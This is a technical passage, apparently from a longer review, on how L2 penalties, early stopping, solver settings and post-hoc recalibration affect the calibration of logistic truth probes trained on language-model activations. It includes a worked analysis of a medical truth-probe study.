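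The probe can't fit the labels exactly, because it uses a logistic function while the labels follow a probit one. With τ = 0.5, no penalty and unlimited data, the probe is still overconfident for scores between 0.5 and about 0.937 and underconfident above that. A single λ can't correct errors in both directions. At the moderate score and higher noise level also tested (p = 0.75, τ = 2), the remaining error is only about 0.001, so for most purposes the mismatch between the two functions matters much less than the length of w.

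### Choosing λ by validation error or by validation loss

Most people choose λ by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Clarté and colleagues compare the value that minimises the share of misclassified items (λ_error) with the value that minimises the log loss (λ_loss).

Classifiers trained with λ_error and λ_loss are almost equally accurate, with test errors that differ by about 0.0001 at τ = 0.5, but their confidence differs much more. For most combinations of noise and sample size, λ_loss is larger and gives a significantly less overconfident classifier. With few examples per dimension, λ_loss makes the classifier mildly underconfident. With many examples and noisy labels, the order reverses and λ_error gives the better-calibrated scores.

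The reason log loss usually does better is visible if one multiplies all validation logits by a factor k. The classifications don't change, so the validation error is the same for every k. The log loss is lowest at k = 1 only if

Σ (score − label) · logit = 0

over the validation set, which is the condition for a calibration slope of 1 when the intercept is fixed at 0. Minimising log loss over λ comes close to imposing this condition, but not exactly, because λ also turns w. Platt scaling finds the best k directly. One can therefore choose λ for its ranking and set the length afterwards on separate data, instead of asking a single number to do both jobs.

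In their results, λ_loss gives better calibration than λ_error, but its scores aren't necessarily better estimates for individual items, because calibration is a property of averages. Among items that the classifier scores at 0.75, the average Bayes-optimal probability (the best estimate anyone could make from the same training data) is usually closer to 0.75 under λ_loss, but the probabilities vary more from item to item. Part of the difference may come from comparing different items, since a shorter w gives a score of 0.75 to items farther from the hyperplane.

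Even a λ derived from correct prior knowledge can leave a probe overconfident, so it does not remove the need for validation. An L2 penalty is equivalent to assuming that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution, and the fitted vector is then the single most probable one given the data. Clarté and colleagues test this with labels from a logistic model and a penalty that matches the true distribution of w* exactly (C = 1 in scikit-learn). The resulting classifier is overconfident and has a higher ECE than with either λ_error or λ_loss, both of which are stronger penalties over the range they examine. It uses only the most probable vector, whereas the Bayes-optimal classifier averages the predictions of all plausible ones, which pulls its scores towards 0.5. Clarté and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier is calibrated at every p.

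### How probing papers choose it

Work on language models often chooses the L2 penalty by a criterion that depends little or not at all on sharpness. Accuracy is a weak guide even to the size of the penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trained logistic probes on the activations of TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables, with C from 0.01 to 100. On every layer, the mean accuracy over 45 data sets at C = 1 was within 0.012 of that at C = 0.1 and at C = 10. As the two-point example shows, changing λ a hundredfold can move a logit by several units, so choosing λ by accuracy within such a range may leave the sharpness close to arbitrary.

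AUROC has the same weakness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained correctness probes on a model that runs its layers four times per token. The input combined three layers from all four passes, for a total of 24,576 numbers. Kirin standardised the features, reduced them to principal components and fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty, choosing the number of components and the penalty by cross-validation. Standardising the features fixes their scale, and reducing them limits how easily the probe can separate its training set. But Kirin evaluates the probes by AUROC, and if accuracy or AUROC also guides the cross-validation, the penalty is chosen to give w a good direction, and the length of w is a by-product.

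Kirin's cross-validation keeps all answers to the same question in the same fold. This matters for confidence too. If one answer to a question is in the training data and another is in the validation data, the probe can gain from recognising the question. Validation then makes memorisation look useful and tends to favour a weaker penalty, and so sharper scores, than new questions would justify. (This is an inference about λ; Kirin reports that leakage between related items had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.)

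Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used ridge regression, which fits a linear function by minimizing squared error plus an L2 penalty, with no logistic function at the end. The target was either whether an answer was correct or the fraction of 50 sampled answers that were correct. They tried a broad range of penalties and kept the one with the best validation performance. If performance means R², the measure they report for how well these probes fit, the criterion depends on the probe's length, because R² falls when predictions are too spread out or too close to the mean. A correlation would not change with the spread. A ridge probe can return values below 0 or above 1, so its output needs at least clipping before it can be read as a probability.

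Xi and colleagues came closest to selecting for calibration. They searched over layers, two places within a layer to read the activations, and eleven values of C from 0.0025 to 5, and ranked the combinations by a composite of several measures on validation questions. When they checked how much the choice mattered, they used the Brier score, which also depends on the length of w, to decide which probes were practically tied with the best one.

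### A guarantee, and why it doesn't cover linear probes

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove that an L2 penalty can keep calibration error small without any recalibration. Their measure avoids the bins of ECE. It is the largest possible value of

E[ h(score) · (label − score) ]

over all functions h with values between −1 and 1 that never change faster than the score does. If scores around 0.9 are systematically too high, some h that is negative near 0.9 will detect it.

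In the basic version of the theorem, the probe minimises average squared error plus λ times its squared norm. If training reaches the minimum, the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most √λ. This is because adjusting the scores with a smooth function h would raise the penalty by at most λ. The adjustment therefore can't lower the average squared error by more than λ, or the total would fall below its minimum.

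This step requires the adjusted predictor to belong to the family searched in training and to have a bounded norm. The first condition is hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami show that, when the input is a single number, it holds for regression with a Laplace kernel, which predicts from an input's similarity to each training example. It fails for the same kernel when the input consists of two or more numbers, and it fails for a Gaussian kernel. For kernels flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, they prove a weaker bound that shrinks more slowly as n grows.

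A linear probe meets neither condition. Adding a nonlinear function of w·x to w·x makes the result nonlinear, and linear functions of the activations can't approximate every continuous function. The theorem therefore applies to recalibrating a probe's logit with a kernel method, but not to the probe itself.

The bounds are also far too loose to give useful numbers at the sample sizes used in probing. On new data, the single-input bound contains √λ, which grows with the penalty, plus an overfitting term that shrinks as the penalty grows. For the Laplace kernel, the overfitting term is 30/√(nλ). Even with the best λ, it would take about 144 million examples to bring the sum of these two terms below 0.1.

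The trade-off appears in their simulations. With one input and a fixed sample size, the calibration error of both ridge and logistic regression first falls and then rises as λ increases. When λ becomes extremely large, logistic regression returns the base rate for every item, and its smooth calibration error and ECE both approach zero.

Choosing λ by ECE alone can be misleading because ECE can depend on the number of bins. In the two-point example with λ = 10, the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, although the probe is right 84% of the time. ECE is 0.33 with ten equal bins but 0 with fifteen. The calibration slope is 34 in both cases, which shows the underconfidence. Choosing by Brier score or log loss would lead to λ = 0.1 instead.

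### Evidence from real activations

No published study seems to have varied λ alone on a language model's activations and reported calibration at each value. The limit on ‖ŵ‖ and the effect of rescaling follow from algebra, so they hold for truth probes too. Two other claims are inferences from theory and simulated Gaussian data: that a truth probe goes from over- to underconfidence as λ grows, and that validation loss picks a better-calibrated λ than validation error does. The first is safer, because shrinking all the logits far enough makes any probe with useful rankings underconfident, but the λ at which the change happens has to be measured for each model and layer.

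For each model, Xi and colleagues took the 40 probes from their search whose Brier scores on validation questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were within 0.005 of the best. They measured the worst ECE among these 40 on other question sets. For Qwen3-14B, the chosen probe had an ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions, while the worst of the 40 had 0.079. On NQ-open the figures were 0.078 and 0.164. Probes that looked equivalent in validation could thus differ several-fold in calibration on new kinds of question. But the 40 differ in C, layer and where the activation was read, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty. Taking the worst of 40 also exaggerates the typical difference. Xi and colleagues excluded the fits at C = 5, the weakest penalty in the search, after the solver gave convergence warnings.

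*PRISM* (2026) ran a cleaner sweep on images, training logistic probes on frozen features from models for pathology slides and varying C from 0.01 to 100. The details of the probe had little effect on how the models compared in discrimination when the test data came from the same source as the training data, but they did affect how the models compared in calibration. A contrast between probes trained with 1% and with 100% of the labels was pronounced only at C = 1, and it reversed under stronger regularization. Some of this may come from how C is defined. With C fixed, cutting the training set to a hundredth of its size makes λ a hundred times larger, so the two groups of probes differ in penalty as well as in data.

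The usual penalty can be too strong for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their features and links. These models are often underconfident, and *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) traces this to weight decay, an L2 penalty applied during training, on the last layer. In its analysis of a training step, this penalty affects the output probabilities only by multiplying the logits by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Reducing the penalty on the last layer improved calibration, while changing it in all layers was far less effective and often reduced accuracy. The last layer is much like a probe, since it is a linear classifier on the features below it, but those features change during training, while a probe's activations stay fixed.

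## Early stopping as a limit on confidence

When a probe starts at w = 0, its weights grow gradually during training. If training ends after a finite number of steps, the weights are finite even when the activations are separable and there is no penalty. The length of training therefore limits confidence in much the same way as λ does.

In this section, t is the training time, meaning the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A hundred steps of size 0.1 and a thousand of size 0.01 both give t = 10 and lead to nearly the same weights. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, use an inequality that holds for gradient descent with a small enough step size. For any weight vector u,

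‖w_t − u‖² / (2t) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖² / (2t)

where L is the average training loss. Setting u = 0, where L is ln 2, gives

‖w_t‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 · t)

An L2 penalty of λ = 1/t puts the same limit on the length of w, and again w is often much shorter than the limit.

### The two training points under gradient flow

Take again one true statement at x = 1 and one false statement at x = −1, with no penalty. Gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes w at the rate

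dw/dt = 1 / (1 + e^w)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1

For large t, w is close to ln t. Substituting e^w = t + 1 − w into the condition for the penalized minimum, λw = 1/(1 + e^w), gives λ = 1/(w(t + 2 − w)). This is the λ that would produce the same w, and it is roughly 1/(t ln t) for large t. The last column again assumes that the sign of x matches the label for 84% of new statements.

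| Training time t | w | Score at x = 1 | Matching λ | Calibration slope on new statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 3.7 |
| 5.9 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.096 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 0.0022 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.00015 | 0.24 |

The probe goes from underconfident to overconfident at t = 5.9. If the sign of x matched 97% of new labels, this would happen at about t = 35.

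The scale of the activations also matters. Multiplying them by 10 makes the gradient 10 times larger, and each change in w then moves the logits 10 times further. The logits therefore grow 100 times as fast, and stopping at t = 10 gives the score of 0.999 that took until t = 1,000 at the original scale. The learning rate and number of steps are little help in predicting confidence without the norm of the activations.

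### Where the match with a penalty fails

Some λ always reproduces the result of stopping at t when the probe has a single weight, but one λ may not match every weight when there are several. Suppose the training set also contains a true and a false statement at 10 and −10 along a second, perpendicular axis. At t = 20, the signed logits are 2.18 for the first pair and 6.90 for the second. A penalty of 0.023 gives the first pair the same logit but the second pair only 5.9. Matching the second pair would take a penalty of 0.0073. Because the two methods weight the axes in different proportions, the directions of w differ, in this case by about 2.5 degrees.

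Wu and colleagues prove that, for any convex, smooth loss and any t, the stopped vector and the vector for λ = 1/t are at most 45 degrees apart, and the stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other. Lengths in this range can produce widely different confidence. If the penalized probe gives a statement 0.9, a probe with the same direction and a length in this range could give it between 0.78 and 0.9995. In the original two-point example, the stopped weight is only 1.3 times the penalized one at t = 1,000.

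On separable data, both methods approach the maximum-margin direction as t grows and λ shrinks, so the angle between their weight vectors tends to 0. The distance between the vectors also tends to 0, for a suitable λ at each t, if the support vectors span the same space as all the training activations. Without this condition, the distance can grow. Wu and colleagues also give a counterexample with two true statements, at (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Both lie on the margin, but the first alone determines the maximum-margin direction. The weight on the second axis grows at slightly different rates under the two methods, and the distance between the vectors increases at least in proportion to ln ln ‖w‖. Since ln ln 1,000 is only 1.9, this divergence is mostly of theoretical interest.

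### A proof that stopping helps calibration

In their main results, Wu and colleagues compare stopping training at a well-chosen time with training to convergence. Like Bai and colleagues, they assume Gaussian activations and labels drawn from a logistic model with a true weight vector w*. The true logits have bounded variance, so the labels are noisy and even w* misclassifies a fixed share of new examples. The activations vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, which makes the training set separable.

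Their measure of calibration is stricter than ECE:

C(w) = E[ (σ(w·x) − P(true | x))² ]

C(w) compares each score with the true probability for that particular activation, while ECE compares averages over statements with similar scores. A probe that always returns the base rate has an ECE of 0 but a positive C(w). C(w) is at most half the excess log loss, which is the probe's expected log loss minus that of w*. So if the excess is 0.02, the scores differ from the true probabilities by at most 0.1 in root mean square.

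The proof requires stopping early enough to keep w short but late enough for w to pick up the signal. Wu and colleagues keep the k components of w* that contribute most to the true logits, and stop at the first step where w's training loss is no higher than that of this shortened vector. By the inequality above, w was at most twice as long as the shortened vector one step earlier. The excess log loss then has an upper bound with two parts, one for estimating the k components from n examples and one for the signal in the components left out. If k grows slowly enough with n, both parts tend to 0, so the early-stopped probe's scores approach the true probabilities for every problem that meets the assumptions.

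Without early stopping, by contrast, the expected log loss tends to infinity and C(w) stays above a positive constant for any sequence of weight vectors whose length grows without limit while their direction converges. This happens because the scores approach 0 or 1, while a fixed share of examples have true probabilities well away from both. The argument doesn't depend on the optimizer, so it also applies to an L2 penalty that shrinks to zero.

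A further theorem shows that rescaling the weights after training can't always remove the whole disadvantage. Under some extra conditions, every probe that classifies all its training examples correctly has a classification error that exceeds the best possible error by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Rescaling doesn't change this error, because it doesn't depend on the length of w. Halving the lower bound requires quadrupling ln n, which means going from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, when w* has finite length, the excess error shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/4), so 16 times as many examples halve the upper bound.

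The extra conditions limit what this implies for truth probes. They require that only a few independent components of the activation carry the signal, and that the number of dimensions be at least a large constant times n ln n, where n is the number of statements. For 2,000 statements, n ln n alone is about 15,000, which is more dimensions than most activations have.

Nobody can compute the stopping time from the proof, because it depends on w*. Wu and colleagues say that stopping this way is "not a practical algorithm" and describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. In practice, people tune the stopping time on validation data, a procedure the theorems don't analyse. Wu and colleagues also note that the upper bounds carry over easily to L2-penalized logistic regression, so their results give no reason to prefer early stopping to a well-chosen λ.

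In their simulation, which has 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, log loss and classification error both come close to the best possible values at a suitable stopping time and rise again once the classifier fits every training label. The logistic model may be wrong for truth probes. If it is, the bound on log loss can still hold, with w* redefined as the vector that minimises expected log loss, but the bound no longer implies anything about calibration.

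### Which quantity decides when to stop

To choose a stopping point, people usually measure the probe on validation data after each epoch (one pass through the training set) and keep the weights from the best epoch. In the two-point example, validation accuracy is 84% at every t above 0, and AUROC doesn't change either. Choosing by accuracy would return scores barely above 0.5 if ties go to the first epoch, and scores as extreme as the training budget allows if ties go to the last. Validation log loss, by contrast, has a single minimum, at t = 5.9.

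On real activations w also turns during training, so accuracy and AUROC do change, but they respond only to the turning. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, separate the two effects for activations that are Gaussian within each class, with the same covariance in both and equally many true and false statements. Let s be the standard deviation of the logits within one class, and A the accuracy. With the offset at its correct value,

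calibration slope = 2Φ⁻¹(A) / s

At 84% accuracy, the probe is calibrated when s is about 2. If training stretches the logits until s is 6, the calibration slope is 0.33. Further training can increase s without limit, but the accuracy A can't exceed that of the best linear probe.

Stopping at the lowest validation loss doesn't guarantee a slope of 1. Log loss, like the Brier score, is the sum of calibration error and a remainder, which Berta and colleagues call refinement error. The two usually reach their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total is a compromise. If calibration error reaches its minimum first, the weights keep growing after that point and the chosen probe is somewhat overconfident. If refinement error reaches its minimum first, training stops while the weights are still too small, and the probe is underconfident.

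They derive when each case occurs for logistic regression by varying λ instead of the stopping time. When many features are about equally informative, calibration error is nearly always lowest at a stronger penalty than the one that minimizes refinement error. When there are a few informative features among many poor ones, the order tends to reverse. Which case applies to a language model's activations is an open question.

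Berta and colleagues propose multiplying the validation logits by the best single factor after every epoch (temperature scaling, or Platt scaling without an intercept), comparing the epochs by the loss after this step, and rescaling the chosen probe at the end. On image classifiers, this gave a lower test log loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss and then rescaling. It also helped in most cases on 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, whereas stopping on accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after rescaling. These results count against Soudry and colleagues' advice to stop on validation error, at least for anyone who wants probabilities. The results were noisier on small data sets, and Berta and colleagues warn that their criterion can overfit a small validation set. This could affect a truth probe trained on 2,000 statements, since holding out 10% leaves only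 200 for validation.

Probing papers use different validation criteria to choose a checkpoint or setting. Sarfati and colleagues held out 10% of their training questions and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They credit this choice for raw scores that they considered calibrated without rescaling. Kirin also trained probes to rank candidate answers, with 60 full-batch steps of Adam, and chose among 36 settings by how often the top-ranked answer was right on validation data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) chose among eight penalties from 0.0001 to 1,000 by mean AUROC. Top-answer accuracy and AUROC suit probes that only need to rank, but they do not control the length of w.

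Letting training settings determine a probe's confidence is a bigger problem if someone later reads its scores as probabilities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses truth probes to estimate the probability a language model assigns to something being real. It keeps a layer's probe only if its AUROC on the training set is at least 0.95. The sharpness of these probes depends on a fixed penalty (C = 0.01 with 1,600 statements, equivalent to λ = 0.0625) rather than on this cutoff.

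### Solver settings as hidden regularization

Many papers use a fixed number of training steps and describe no stopping rule. The step size and the length of training still limit how large the weights grow. For gradient descent, doubling the step size has about the same effect as doubling the number of epochs, since both double t. For Adam, whose steps stay about as large as the learning rate, the sum of the learning rates over all steps has a similar role.

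*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained logistic truth probes with Adam for 1,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Without weight decay, those steps could move each weight by about 1, so a probe with 4,096 weights could reach a length of about 64. The same weight decay setting can lead to very different confidence depending on the implementation. PyTorch's standard Adam adds it to the gradient as an L2 penalty with λ = 0.1, which limits the length of w to 3.7 at the minimum of the loss. AdamW, a common variant, instead shrinks the weights directly by the learning rate times the decay, which here is 0.01% per step, or about 10% over the whole run.

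Several such limits often act at once. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) trained its probes with AdamW for up to 30 epochs, stopping after three epochs without improvement. The weight decay of 0.01 had almost no effect because, at the peak learning rate of 0.0002, it would shrink the weights by 2% over 10,000 steps. The label smoothing of 0.05 probably mattered far more. It replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, either 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.975 and 0.025, depending on the convention. The training loss then rises if a score goes beyond its target, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights even on separable data.

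A learning-rate schedule can also stop training gradually. *ICR Probe* (2025), which trains a detector for false model outputs, always runs for 50 epochs but halves the learning rate whenever the validation loss fails to improve for five epochs in a row. If the loss stopped improving at epoch 10, the remaining 40 epochs would amount to about 10 at the original rate.

For solvers that run until convergence, the stopping tolerance matters most when the penalty is weak or absent. By default, scikit-learn's logistic regression stops once no component of the gradient exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 iterations. In the unpenalized two-point example, the gradient of the average loss is 1/(1 + e^w), which falls below 0.0001 at w = 9.2. The solver would report convergence there, with scores of about 0.9999, although the loss has no minimum. Raising the tolerance to 0.01 would end training at a logit of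 about 4.6 and a score of 0.99.

If a penalized solver converges properly, neither the tolerance nor the iteration cap has much effect. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) allowed its linear correctness probes up to 500 iterations, but with standardized inputs and a C of 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty probably determined the length of w. When a solver gives a convergence warning, as in the fits that Xi and colleagues excluded, the iteration cap limits the length of w along with the penalty. Changing the solver or the cap could then change the scores even if C stays the same.

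### Calibration over training epochs

No published work appears to report a truth probe's ECE or calibration slope epoch by epoch. The closest probe experiment, in *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026), measures how much computation one can save by ending a model's reasoning early, with a target error rate of 10%. Between epochs 10 and 50, the savings of a probe with 5,100 parameters rose from 0.443 to 0.464, with a peak of 0.476 at epoch 40, while those of a version with 1.3 million parameters fell steadily from 0.414 to 0.324. The larger probe clearly overfitted, but the method chooses its threshold to meet the error target, so the decline probably reflects worse ranking more than overly extreme scores.

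The evidence is more direct for whole networks. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on image classification and multiple-choice questions. Training past the early checkpoints added little accuracy but substantially increased calibration error. This fits the theory for linear probes, but Xie and colleagues attribute part of the loss of calibration to the networks' features, which also change during training. That cause doesn't apply to a probe on fixed activations.

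## A medical truth probe trained with the default penalty

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained the probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* with scikit-learn's default penalty, C = 1. They report ranking and calibration both on text like the training data and on the same facts in other writing styles, so the theory can be compared with real activations.

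The dataset was built from 500 questions in MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, each paired once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of a clinical note, and the slang of an internet comment. In the clinical-note style, one question reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

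The four language models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained a question, an answer and a request to judge, yes or no, whether the answer was medically correct. The probe's input was the activation at the last token of the question. The training set contained 800 textbook-style statements, one correct and one wrong for each of 400 facts. The other 100 facts gave 200 test statements in each style.

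The activations have 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, or about 3 to 5 per training statement, so a hyperplane can almost certainly separate the two classes whatever the labels are. Probes that Mishra and colleagues trained on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 on the test facts, so the probes trained on real labels did learn something that carries over to new statements.

### Results in the training style

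For textbook prose, the results on all 200 test statements were:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Raw ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 64.0% | 0.268 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 69.5% | 0.224 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 73.5% | 0.194 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 74.0% | 0.199 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 70.3% | 0.221 |

The AUROCs are slightly inflated because Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer on the same test statements. Answer length may also have raised them, since Sonnet's correct answers tended to be longer than its wrong ones. A classifier that only counts words has an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements. Newly trained probes had a mean AUROC of 0.653 on the original MedQA answers, where counting words is almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

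ECE alone doesn't show whether a probe is overconfident or underconfident, but here the accuracy helps. If a probe is underconfident throughout, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence in the class it predicts. That confidence is never below 0.5. Gemma-2-2B's probe has an accuracy of 64%, so underconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 0.14, about half the observed value.

The number of confident mistakes also suggests that the probe is overconfident. For Gemma-2-2B, the counts can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) that the paper reports at a threshold of 0.98. The probe scored 49 of the 200 textbook statements at about 0.98 or higher, and 6 of those were wrong. A calibrated probe would have made about one such mistake.

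If every score were exactly 0 or 1, ECE would equal the error rate. For all four models, ECE is about three quarters of the error rate, which suggests that most scores were close to 0 or 1. If the whole ECE comes from overconfidence, the average confidence was about 0.92, compared with an accuracy of 70%.

Some errors were extreme. On a question about p-values, Llama-3-8B's probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. It also gave 0.000 to a correct answer that said bromocriptine was *not* the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. That error may reflect a general difficulty with negated statements.

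### Results in other styles

Ranking became worse when the style changed. The mean AUROC over the four models fell from 0.775 to 0.728 for patient language, 0.696 for colloquial text and 0.631 for clinical notes. The mean raw ECE rose from 0.221 to 0.283, 0.318 and 0.336. Over all 16 combinations of model and style the lowest ECE was 0.194, and the average was 0.29. (The higher average of 0.341 comes from the half of the test set that Mishra and colleagues kept for testing recalibration.)

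Llama-3-8B's probe is an example of what happened to the scores. The best threshold in this table maximises the share of correct statements that score above it minus the share of wrong statements that do.

| Style | AUROC | Raw ECE | Best threshold | Statements scored above 0.5, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.199 | 0.64 | 100 |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.265 | 0.97 | 73 |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 0.331 | 1.00 | 149 |
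| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.305 | 0.04 | 64 |

The differences in the best threshold are partly noise. In patient language, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.97 raises the accuracy only from 64.5% to 67.5%, or by six statements. The last column, again calculated from accuracy and F1, is more reliable evidence. Exactly half of the statements in every style are correct, but the probe classified three quarters of the clinical notes and a third of the colloquial statements as correct.

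A shift in the activations would have this effect. If a change of style adds the same vector δ to every activation, it adds w·δ to every logit. All the scores then move up or down together, with their ranking within the style unchanged, and they move further when w is longer.

The scores were also far too extreme in the new styles. Of the 200 clinical notes, 76 scored at least 0.995, and 23 of these (30%) were wrong. In colloquial text, 116 statements scored below about 0.04, and 40 of these (34%) were correct.

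### How much confidence the penalty allows

With C = 1 and n = 800, λ is 1/800 = 0.00125. The limit on the length of w derived earlier is then

‖ŵ‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 · 800) ≈ 33

With a w of this length, moving an activation one unit in the direction of w changes the logit by 33. A logit of 5.3 already gives a score of 0.995, so this limit hardly restrains the probe unless the activations vary very little along w.

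The actual length is usually well below the limit and depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose all 800 training statements lie at the same distance from the hyperplane, half on each side, and differ in no other way. The condition for the minimum in the two-point example then gives:

| Distance from the hyperplane | Length of w | Logit of a true training statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
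| 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.9999 |

The same C can therefore produce a probe with moderate scores or one with scores close to 0 or 1. Mishra and colleagues list the L2 penalty, C = 1 and a cap of 1,000 solver iterations, but they don't mention standardizing the activations. If they did not, the scale of the activations would differ between models and between layers, and so would the effective strength of the penalty.

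Standardizing the features wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. If a probe were trained with C = 1 on 800 randomly labeled statements, using 4,096 independent Gaussian features with a variance of 1, the training logits would reach about 6 in the correct direction, and w would have a length of about 3. Half of all new statements would score above 0.88 or below 0.12, even though the probe could do no better than chance. Real features are strongly correlated, so the numbers would differ, but the default penalty is weak for a training set with so many more features than statements.

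Mishra and colleagues did not vary C, so it is still an inference that the weak penalty caused the overconfidence. An error in the direction of w also makes a probe overconfident, and 800 statements are few for estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions. Mishra and colleagues also trained a mass-mean probe and a small neural network, but they report only ranking performance for those, so comparing the probes can't show whether the penalty was the cause. Training probes with several values of C on the same activations and comparing their calibration slopes would show this. It would take little compute, since the entire original set of probes took one to two hours on ordinary processors.

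### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both methods leave the probe unchanged and learn a correction from held-out statements. Mishra and colleagues used 50 of the 100 test facts (100 statements) to fit the correction and the other 50 to measure ECE.

Platt scaling fits the intercept α and slope β described earlier and replaces each new score with σ(α + βz). A β below 1 has the same effect as shortening w, and α corrects a shift in all the logits.

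In the p-value example, Platt scaling changed the scores of 1.000 and 0.003 to 0.795 and 0.249, which still ranks the wrong answer above the correct one. If the input was the logit, β was below 0.19, and the weight vector was more than five times too long. But the paper describes the method as a transform of "the raw scores", which could mean the numbers between 0 and 1. In that case, all rescaled scores would lie between about 0.25 and 0.80, and raw scores of 0.999 and 0.999999 would become practically identical. Using logits avoids this loss of information.

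Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower probability. One sorts the calibration statements by score and replaces neighbouring labels with their average wherever they are in the wrong order. Suppose eight statements, from the lowest score to the highest, have these labels:

0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

The second label is higher than the third and fourth, so all three become 1/3. The fifth is higher than the sixth, so both become 1/2. The result never decreases:

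0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1

A new statement receives the value assigned to its raw score. This method can correct a curve of any rising shape, while Platt scaling adjusts only two numbers. But it is risky with little data. In the example, two true statements at the top are enough to assign a probability of 1 to every future statement with such a high score.

The results for the medical probes, averaged over the four models, were:

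| Style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues count an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations met that threshold (Gemma-2-2B on textbook prose, with 0.048), and they conclude that recalibration is necessary but not sufficient. That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for textbook prose. If a perfectly calibrated probe gave 100 test statements scores spread evenly over the six bins between 0.2 and 0.8, its ECE would still be about 0.09 by chance, so both methods did about as well as a test of this size can show.

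The calibration set is small too. With 100 statements, the standard error of α is at least about 0.2, which is enough to move a score from 0.50 to 0.55.

They attribute the weaker results of isotonic regression to overfitting. But calibration sets of the same size should lead to similar overfitting in every style, and isotonic regression's ECE was almost as low as Platt scaling's on textbook prose. The large gaps appear only in the other three styles. Their description of the method doesn't make clear whether they refitted the corrections for each style or used the ones fitted on textbook prose throughout. Using the textbook corrections throughout would explain the pattern better, although the numbers don't prove that they did so.

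### Why a correction may not carry over

A correction learned on textbook prose can give wrong scores for statements in another style. If the new style adds 4 to every logit and the correction multiplies logits by β = 0.2, the rescaled logits are all 0.8 too high, and a statement that should score 0.50 scores 0.69. Platt scaling cannot remove this shift without labelled statements in the new style.

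The slope changes as well, because a probe that ranks less well has less reason to be confident. The earlier formula for the slope with Gaussian logits, where s is their standard deviation within one class, can be rewritten in terms of AUROC:

β = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / s

AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.631 for clinical notes. If s stays the same, β must fall by 56%, and a statement that scores 0.80 with the textbook correction should then score about 0.65.

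The problem is worse on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where the probes trained on MedQA had a mean AUROC of only 0.561. By the same formula, a score of 0.80 should become 0.57. Fitting a new α and β would recalibrate the scores, but most would then be close to one half and of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

### When Platt scaling is the best possible correction

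*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) identifies conditions under which Platt scaling does at least as well as any other correction of the logit, even for a probe with thousands of weights. The inputs x must be Gaussian, and the labels must be drawn with probability σ(w*·x), where w*·x has a variance of 1. The probe may use any convex loss and penalty, and the number of dimensions may be comparable to the number of training examples.

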